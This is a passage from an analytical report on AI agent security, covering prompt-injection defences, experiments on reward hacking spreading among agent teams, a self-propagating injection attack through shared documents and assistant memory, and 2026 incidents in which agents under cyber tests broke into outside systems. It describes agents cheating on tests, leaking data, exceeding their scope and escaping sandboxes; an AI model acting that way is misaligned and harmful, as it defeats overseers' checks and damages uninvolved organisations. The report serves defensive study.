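| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not given |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
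| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

PromptArmor looks like the better choice for the support agent with the $50 refund limit, and CaMeL for the one that could send out the whole customer database.

One agent can use both approaches. FIDES already leaves harmless tools unrestricted, and a developer could reserve the strictest rules for irreversible actions. Filters and better-trained models would then cover what the rules miss, such as slanted summaries and misuse of permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this combination but argues that an independent check must authorise protected actions, because attackers can defeat a model and its guard model together, even by preparing a separate attack on each.

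I find the case for combining them stronger than the case for either alone, though few tests measure the combination directly.

### Verdict

Enforcement is **unchanged** from classical security. Reference monitors and information flow control work for agents whenever someone can state the property formally, such as that untrusted text may not choose the recipient of a payment. The policy is **newly structured**, because nobody can write it in advance for tasks that arrive in natural language and may change a minute later.

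The rules do not protect against misleading data, harm through permitted actions, leaks through the agent's visible choices, or mistakes in the labels or the policy. They also block some legitimate work, and how much varies widely with the model and the task.

Agent developers have to build the checks into the harness and keep untrusted text away from the planning model. Makers of tools and websites have to offer actions with clear meanings and label the data they return. Companies that deploy agents have to decide which sources to trust and which actions need a strict rule. Users have to grant the exceptions, so the system should ask them rarely and show them where the data came from.

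## Networks of agents that copy each other's cheating

CaMeL and FIDES depend on someone deciding which sources to distrust. When agents work in a team, much of what each one reads comes from the other agents, whose work it is supposed to build on. Work that contains no instructions and that no attacker has tampered with can still lead an agent to break its rules.

The best evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, if a test expects a program to return 12 for a certain input, an agent can write a program that recognises that input and returns 12 without solving the problem. Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models on how such cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports the results. Vaid preregistered the experiments,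 recording each design and its predictions beforehand. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round, and four in five ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Tests that only a cheat could pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests it could run. One expected answer in the file was wrong, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade changing or bypassing the tests and writing code for particular test inputs, and they required an agent that could not finish to stop and explain why. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. Software flagged likely cheating, and language models that were not shown the experimental condition checked the flagged submissions.

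When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of four or 16, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests in the file and "rejected" otherwise. No correct program could pass these tests, so every accepted entry was a cheat and honest entries were labelled "rejected".

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may exist because problems that are easy to cheat on produce more cheats both in the record and afterwards. Vaid avoided this weakness in another experiment by planting the record and varying only the number of accepted cheats in it.

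| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate without any example probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that the automatic check accepts any code that passes the tests in the file. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and agents without it cheated in four of 68. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

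### Rejections and warnings

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat under different labels. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw a reviewed cheat went on to cheat. This is far below the rate after a cheat was accepted, but about five times the rate of agents working alone.

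An "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But the record also contains a method that works on a problem where every honest solution fails. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still read the method. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings worked better if they came before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

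The habit of cheating carried over only partly to new tasks. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the habit depended mostly on what was still in the context.

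### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

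Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents can also start cheating unprompted. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour some had found a way to fool the grader, and the method spread through a shared library and private messages. Other agents audited the fraudulent proofs, warned their peers and organised boycotts, but according to Vaid, they lacked the tools to stop the spread.

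### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Models differ widely in how often they copy cheating, and their order changes with the set-up. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models in a way that led them to bypass their tests, for instance by adding a file that makes failed tests appear to pass. They then gave other models ten of these models' passing programs as reference code. Claude Opus 4.7 used the bypass in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 could revise its code after a failed attempt, it cheated in about 25% of those cases.

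Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes common. Let *x* be the small share of passing programs that cheat, and suppose each agent reads *k* of them. The chance that it sees one cheat is then about *kx*. If it adopts a cheat it has seen with probability θ, about *kx*θ of all attempts are new cheats. Honest attempts pass at a rate *u*, so the share of cheats among passing programs in the next round is about *R* times *x*, where

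$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Cheating spreads if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For example, if agents read five programs and adopt a cheat 10% of the time, *R* is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where 80% of honest attempts pass, and 2 on hard tasks, where 25% pass. At an *R* of 2, the cheat doubles each round. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks. But on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro spread one cheat further at each step, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

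Vaid's rates come from a setting where no honest program could pass the faulty tests, so *u* was close to zero and there were no honest passes to dilute the cheats. Copying should be less common in teams whose tests are mostly correct and more common in teams working on problems near the limit of their ability.

### Planted text that travels in shared documents

An attacker can exploit the same connections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests an attack that combines prompt injection with the memory of personal assistants. It simulates 36 settings, such as a customer support team or a household, with three to 12 people each. Every person has an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact each other and only read and write the documents that their users exchange.

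The attacker planted instructions in a single document. They told the assistant to remember a goal, such as promoting a political agenda, and to pass every document it later wrote through the attacker's outside service, which added a copy of the instructions to each one. When another person's assistant read one of these documents, the cycle repeated.

| Model | Assistants that took on the attacker's goal | Runs in which the text passed through at least four assistants in a row |
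|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the text reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on Luna. Nearly every infected assistant also sent its documents to the attacker. Clearing one assistant's memory does not stop the attack, because the infected documents stay in circulation. In one run, a single document accounted for 22 of 30 infections.

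The researchers tuned the attack text for each model. This took 4,002 trial jobs for Luna, and they stopped after 571 on Grok 4.6 because of the cost. Ordinary controls, such as an allowlist for outgoing connections or asking the user before an upload to a new address, block the attacker's service. A classifier that checked text before it entered memory caught every infected entry from the main attack and wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones, though an attacker who knew about it might change the wording to evade it.

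### Worms, intruders and faulty nodes

A computer worm uses a software flaw to run its code on another machine, copies itself there and repeats. In lateral movement, a human intruder on one machine uses stolen logins to reach the next. Both spread along network connections, so administrators divide the network into segments and let machines reach only what they need.

Segmentation slows the spread of ideas among agents too. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas such as AI supremacy in one of six coding agents and told it to convert the others. Adoption fell sharply when that agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest. In Hu and colleagues' formula, fewer connections mean a smaller *k*. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed those messages in a fully connected team. Messages developed to survive two hand-offs spread steadily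 along much longer chains. A short warning about such ideas in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely.

Copied cheating differs from a worm or lateral movement in what a defender can look for. A worm leaves malicious code, and lateral movement leaves a compromised machine or a stolen login. In Vaid's networks, every agent was an unmodified model under its owner's control, and every message was authentic. A digital signature would have confirmed that the cheat came from a genuine agent. Searching for copies of the cheat would also have failed in the experiment where Vaid checked, because every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

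The theory of distributed systems, such as databases copied across several machines, covers components that misbehave in arbitrary ways. Its classical guarantee holds when fewer than a third of the machines are faulty, so seven machines can tolerate two. The theory assumes that a healthy machine stays healthy after reading a faulty one's messages. Vaid's agents did not vote, so the one-third limit does not apply to them directly. Still, a system designed to tolerate two faulty agents out of seven has little protection if those two can persuade the others to cheat.

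### Agents that pass alone and fail together

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and describes many failures that testing each agent separately would miss. For example, truthful reports can steer a group towards a false belief, and harmless prompt fragments can become harmful when combined.

Yang and colleagues sort failures by what interaction between agents contributes. Interaction may change nothing, make an existing failure worse, create one by combining steps, or threaten something that exists only between agents, such as the independence of their votes. These categories nearly match the four classes used here, but Yang and colleagues compare a group of agents with a single agent, while this report compares agents with ordinary software.

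Their main example is an attack path that crosses several agents. Outside text enters the system, trusted agents pass it on as a task, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each request is valid for the agent that receives it because it comes from another agent entitled to make requests. The violation appears only when somebody traces the request back to the outsider and checks whether the outsider was allowed to take the final action.

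A defence therefore has to track where information came from, who delegated which authority for what purpose, and what agents wrote to shared memory. It has to do this across the whole path and early enough to block the action. A monitor beside one agent captures details but covers only a short stretch of the path. A central monitor covers more of the path, often through coarser logs, and becomes a target itself. Removing the first bad agent is not enough, because its influence may survive in files, memories and credentials.

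The evidence behind much of this is limited. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations. Twenty-one tested failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of those included a single agent for comparison. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44, unlike in open networks, where agents come and go.

Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, and the agents broke a rule about tests, which is very different from stealing data. Theft might spread less easily, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the copying altogether, so the results may not hold for later models.

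### Verdict

The spread along connections is **amplified**. Planted text moves from one assistant to the next much as a worm moves between machines, and segmentation, limits on outgoing connections and checks on stored data still slow it. Its reach and speed strain these defences, because it travels in ordinary documents over connections people need for their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient.

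The way agents copy each other's cheating is **newly structured**. Authentication, malware scanning and fault tolerance all assume that a genuine, uncompromised component follows its rules whatever its neighbours do. An agent that cheats after seeing another agent cheat breaks that assumption without being compromised. Employees also copy each other's misconduct, and organisations have long used independent audits against it. Those audits are a good model for agents, but software engineers have not had to apply them to programs.

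A cheat may pass the audits too, and agents that share a model may make the same mistake. Strict reviewers also reject useful work. The AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats, but even the best rejected some genuine solutions.

Builders of multi-agent systems have the most to do. Vaid advises them to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and to deliver honest agents' warnings before applying that label. They also have to limit which agents read each other's work and record where shared information came from. Model developers should test how models behave when they can see other agents' graded work, since a model that behaves well alone may not in a team. Companies that deploy assistants have to restrict uploads and check what enters memory.

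## July 2026: break-ins by agents under test

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on programming exercises, so nobody outside the experiments was harmed. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on other people's computers and accounts. All three organisations were measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. None had told its agents to attack anyone outside the test.

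The worst-affected company was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity outside the test began | 11 July, in Hugging Face's own systems | April | 25 July |
| Tester found out | 20 July | 23 to 24 July | 28 July |
| Tester stopped the tests | From five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July | On the first day of its review | Within an hour of the alert |
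| Extent | About 17,600 actions | Three incidents in six test runs | 19 actions in ten test runs |

The last row mixes different units. Hugging Face counted individual steps such as commands, AISI counted distinct acts outside the scope of the test, and Anthropic counted whole incidents.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a combination of security signals sorted by language models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents first got data out of its production systems early on a Saturday, and the last action the company could recover came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* attributes part of the delay to alerting. The system had detected the attack but did not get the attention of staff, and the company's defences had blocked one type of attempt for days without anyone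 following up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The figure of 17,600 comes from Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The figure covers 9 to 13 July, so it includes preparation on other companies' systems. The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and took internal credentials and private source code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets.

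OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scanning to a security test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

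Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating a third alert in its own network, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

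OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It calculates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, each involving a different organisation. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published on 30 July.

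AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The staff who ran the test began looking at the agents' activity within minutes and shut down every run within the hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The activity had been going on since 25 July. General network monitoring caught it, and the test itself had no live monitoring. AISI told GitHub and the affected users.

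People outside AISI had stopped the most serious attempts before the alert mattered. An open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted, and a member of the public who distrusted a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance.

Hugging Face, a technology company with a security team, noticed a noisy attack that lasted several days, but the organisations in Anthropic's cases missed short intrusions that used simple methods. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. It said in a July update to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) that it was notifying the owners. An organisation that keeps few logs may learn of such an intrusion only if the tester reviews its own records and reports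 what it finds.

### Filters that stopped the investigators

Hugging Face had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done. Its investigators first gave the attack log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that AISI had tried on The Last Ones, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the log nor the stolen credentials in it left the company.

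The filters failed because an investigator and an attacker who ask what a command does send the same text. Siu and colleagues argue against judging actions by their content for the same reason.

In this case the filters hindered only the defenders, because OpenAI's agents were running without them. The filters are still useful against criminals who rely on the public versions of the models, and Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against them. But defenders need a way past the filters that works on the day of an attack. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider use of its models, which helps only if a company is approved before an attack. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident by security chiefs, argues in writing for the training organisation SANS that companies should also test a capable open-weight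 model in advance. They need no one's permission to do this, but they do need hardware and staff, which a small company may not have.

The evidence was also harder to interpret than usual. Lee describes logs full of the agents' own commentary and scattered test code that looked like rootkits, the tools intruders use to hide their presence. Investigators normally assume that an intruder left each file for a reason. Hugging Face's team could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is an old remedy that works even when nobody can reconstruct what the intruder was doing.

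### An attack that nobody wanted

Classical threat models, from the hostile user that Anderson's panel feared to criminals and spies, assume that some person wants the result.

No person intended the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were trying to get solutions to the test problems. The independent evaluator METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the goal came from the task they had been given. That task was also a bad one for a persistent agent, because 198 of the test's 898 problems have never been solved by any model. AISI likewise found that its agents acted to complete their assignment, and that some had been wrongly led to believe it had no permitted solution.

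Motive matters in classical security when defenders decide what to protect and against whom, though many controls, such as password checks, work regardless of it. A company usually estimates its risk by asking who would gain from attacking it. Hugging Face became a target because agents inferred that it might store material related to their test. An organisation in Anthropic's review became a target because a fictional company in the exercise had a name that matched a real web domain. Neither reason would have appeared in a threat model. The security firm Cyderes similarly says that most defences assume capability and intent occur together.

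Each of the three familiar categories of harm explains part of what happened.

**Insider threat.** An agent under test runs inside its owner's network with access that the owner gave it, as an employee does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) therefore recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits. Limits and logging work well for agents too. Companies also vet insiders, watch for grievances and threaten dismissal or prosecution, but these measures have no obvious equivalent for an agent that exists only for one test. The comparison also does not fit Hugging Face's position, because the agents were outsiders to it.

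**Malware.** Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 as an experiment and that disabled thousands of computers. In both cases, the people running an experiment lost control of it. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and a court convicted him because he had intended that access, though not the damage. OpenAI's staff intended their test to stay in an isolated environment. Malware also does what its author coded, so an analyst who takes one copy apart can recognise the next, whereas two agents running the same model may leave quite different traces.

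Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic's cases come closest to being accidents. The instructions said that the test was a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. But an agent, unlike an ordinary accident, can look for another way when something blocks it. Engineers guard against accidents with several barriers because all of them are unlikely to fail at once, and that reasoning no longer holds when an agent keeps trying until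 it finds a weak point in each barrier. The false instructions also don't fully explain the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued, while a newer research model stopped when it came to the same conclusion.

A hired penetration tester may be a better comparison. The tester attacks a company's systems at its request, under a contract that lists which systems they may touch. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Both organizations could define the scope more clearly. But a human tester knows that tricking a stranger is not allowed even if the contract doesn't say so, and AISI's agents sometimes went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

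### Old mistakes, or agents that find every gap

One lesson security specialists draw from these incidents is that the defenders applied known principles badly. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. In the Hugging Face break-in, Kaspersky points to a service that processed strangers' files without enough isolation, a single stored object that held 136 keys, and one key that registered 181 devices without setting off an alert. It considers none of the agent's techniques new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are what is new, and that least privilege and short-lived credentials are still the fix.

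The other lesson is that capable agents can exploit any security gap. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws, which no administrator could have patched in time. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* stresses that most of the agents' actions failed, but that this hardly mattered because trying again took almost no effort. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Kaspersky and Recorded Future both sell security products, so each has some interest in the lesson it draws.

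Suppose a network has 100 places where an administrator could make a mistake, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing one. A program that tries one place at random finds a mistake 1% of the time, while an agent that tries all 100 finds at least one 63% of the time. If the administrators halve their error rate, the agent still succeeds 39% of the time, and if they cut it to a tenth, 9.5%. Better practice helps against both, but small improvements help proportionally much less against an agent that tries every place.

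What happened at OpenAI is some evidence for the second lesson. OpenAI repaired the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again by a different route. However, the repairs had left the service connected to the tests. On 20 July OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the tests, which an advocate of the older principles would have recommended from the start.

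Agents acted outside the test in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs and in ten of AISI's 122. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection.

A better test would give the same agents the same unsolvable tasks in a closed copy of the internet and vary only the quality of the configuration. If standard fixes brought escapes close to zero, and they stayed there when the agents had ten times as long, bad practice was the main cause of the incidents. If the agents still escaped but took longer, the second lesson would be right. Zero Energy came close to this test. The strongest models got through its well-configured network, but they had been told to attack it and no security team opposed them.

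The same experiment should vary the instructions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models compromised outside infrastructure less than one per cent as often when they ran with the harness and system prompt of its commercial coding agent. How testers set models up may therefore be part of the cause, which neither lesson addresses. But a test that removes safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities cannot rely on a prompt to prevent break-ins.

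I think bad practice is enough to explain Anthropic's three incidents. For OpenAI's, it explains why the alerts led nowhere and why the damage spread so far, but not the previously unknown flaws.

### Verdict

The break-ins are **amplified**, because the agents mostly used known techniques, with more persistence than a human attacker could sustain. The lack of any person who wanted the attack is **newly structured**, because threat models, deterrence and insider vetting are all designed around a person with a motive.

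Controls that check authority regardless of motive still work. They include blocking outgoing connections by default, isolating whatever runs untrusted code, issuing narrow and short-lived credentials, and having people review outside contributions. Lee also recommends planting fake credentials. No legitimate user has a reason to touch them, so any use is a clear warning.

These controls do not stop an agent that finds an unknown flaw in the barrier, so someone has to notice and respond. They also do not protect an organisation from tests it does not know about.

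The testers have the most to do, because they have to contain the agents as they would a real attacker, monitor tests as they run, state which systems are in scope, and promptly tell outsiders what happened. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Organisations connected to the internet have to make sure serious alerts reach a person at weekends and arrange in advance to have a model that will analyse an attack. Model providers have to give verified responders access in advance.

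## Britain's August 2026 advice: who has to do what

The July break-ins happened during laboratory tests, but any organisation that runs an agent can lose control of it. On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published advice for such organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, says the advice is for the designers and operators who build the environments that agents run in. Earlier that month the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detecting incidents after they happen would not be enough, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models*.

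The advice is interim. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance with partners to replace it, but does not appear to have published the new guidance by early December.

### What the NCSC asks for

An organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements. A person can approve actions before they happen (human in the loop), watch and step in when necessary (human on the loop), or leave the agent to work without review (human out of the loop).

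The organisation should then write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, and when it has to stop and ask. The NCSC warns that an agent has no common sense and may take instructions literally. AISI's instructions, for example, had not put real people off limits. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, since the harness can lose them when it condenses a long conversation. It also advises against relying on prompts alone, or on the safeguards built into the model.

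Every agent should run in a sandbox. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, which *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists in full. The last column applies these levels to the data leaks described earlier.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Effect on data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | None |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Blocks unknown servers, but not an approved site that passes data on |
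| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | Blocks leaks to other sites |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | Also keeps the data from the model's provider |

Heaton, who works for a technology consultancy, writes that level 2 closes the route by which an agent leaks what it reads. But in EchoLeak, the data left through an approved domain. The restriction also has to cover DNS lookups, through which Claude Code leaked an access key. An agent at level 3 or 4 cannot search the web or email a supplier, so many useful agents will run at level 2 and depend on how carefully the list of approved domains is maintained.

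The NCSC proposes a similar scale for computing resources, from a machine the agent shares with other work to dedicated hardware. It recommends several layers of isolation because an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox.

Administrators should record the agent's transcripts as well as network traffic and access logs, and store them where nobody can alter them. Turner reports that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours. The Hugging Face intrusion, which reached production systems early on a Saturday, illustrates the risk outside those hours. Administrators should also be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC suggests controls that quickly cut its network access and its connection to the model.

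Most of these measures are older than language models. For example, denying access by default is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. The newer part is planning for a program that its owner trusts but that may still try to get around its limits.

### The stricter guidance from May

In May the NCSC had co-written stricter guidance on what agents should be used for, with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warns against ever giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The NCSC's August advice also describes controls for higher-risk uses, which suggests that the NCSC expected organisations to go further.

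The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and most of those who commented to NIST wanted the same. The agencies add that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

Two of their recommendations look weaker after Vaid's experiments. One is for agents to prove cryptographically that they are running expected, unmodified code, but all of Vaid's agents would have passed that check, including those that cheated. The other is for several agents to approve moderately risky actions, but their agreement is weak evidence if they share a model or read each other's work.

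The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives more attention to users in its separate guidance. It advises training staff to treat an assistant's output as untrusted, especially when the assistant suggests running a command or sharing data. It also warns that an attacker could run up a large bill by triggering a task that keeps repeating.

### Six roles

The joint guidance divides its recommendations among developers, vendors and operators. The cases in the earlier sections need a finer division, because the company that trains a model often doesn't write the harness, and the person who uses an agent rarely sets its permissions.

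| Role | Main duty | Classical counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injected instructions, and test how it behaves with tools | A supplier tests software and fixes its flaws | Training lowers the failure rate but cannot guarantee zero |
| Maker of the harness | Check every tool call in code and ship safe defaults | An operating system enforces permissions | The program chooses its next step while it runs |
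| Organisation that deploys the agent | Set its autonomy and limits, and name who is responsible | A manager accepts the risk of a new system | The limits must include things a human contractor would take for granted |
| Administrator | Provide the sandbox, credentials, logs and shutdown | The same work for servers and staff accounts | The agent may search for gaps in the sandbox |
| User | Describe the task clearly and judge requests for approval | Staff follow security rules and report suspicious messages | One person may face hundreds of decisions in a day |
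| Owner of outside systems | Expose little, limit attempts and watch for intruders | The same defence against human attackers | The intruder may be an agent that nobody told to attack |

The last group never chose to use the agent and usually has no contract with whoever did. On 24 November the NCSC published eight steps for this group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. ARTEX is one of the agent-based security-testing tools that attackers have adopted. The security firm Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running such systems.

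Some of the steps target agents' persistence. Request limits reduce the number of attempts, uninformative error messages make the next attempt harder to plan, and fake credentials waste the agent's time while alerting the defender. The NCSC also recommends challenges that block automated visitors, although these could also block customers' legitimate assistants.

The NCSC asks organisations that run agents to make their traffic easy to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. They could, for example, use network addresses that others can look up and put identifying details in outgoing messages. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it didn't know who was behind it, and its investigators might have found out sooner with such details. These details don't help against criminals, who have no reason to identify themselves.

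In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would develop ways to contain agent incidents and support the people affected. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports that Narayan was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website.

### How far the cloud model carries over

Cloud computing already has a similar division, known as shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The boundary depends on the service. For example, a company that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, but one that rents a finished email service leaves that to the provider.

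Agents follow a similar pattern. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers at once, while people who run OpenClaw have to patch and configure it themselves.

Dividing responsibility for an agent differs from dividing it for a cloud service in two important ways. First, a cloud customer can normally rely on the provider to do its part, since a cleverly worded request does not break the isolation between customers. A model developer cannot promise that the model will ignore every injected instruction, so the customer has to plan for the developer's part to fail. Second, the cloud arrangement has two parties, who can write the division into a contract, while an agent's actions also affect outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who have not agreed to any division.

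### How people handle permission prompts

Both sets of advice rely on people to approve risky actions. Classical security has long done the same, for example by requiring a second person to approve a payment. Agents request approval much more often, and several 2026 studies suggest that people review such requests poorly.

The most direct test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated check. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

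| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake, although they knew they were being evaluated.

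Fatigue explains part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on they approved roughly five in six, so asking less often would not be enough.

Another reason is that an approval prompt may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but permits whatever the script contains.

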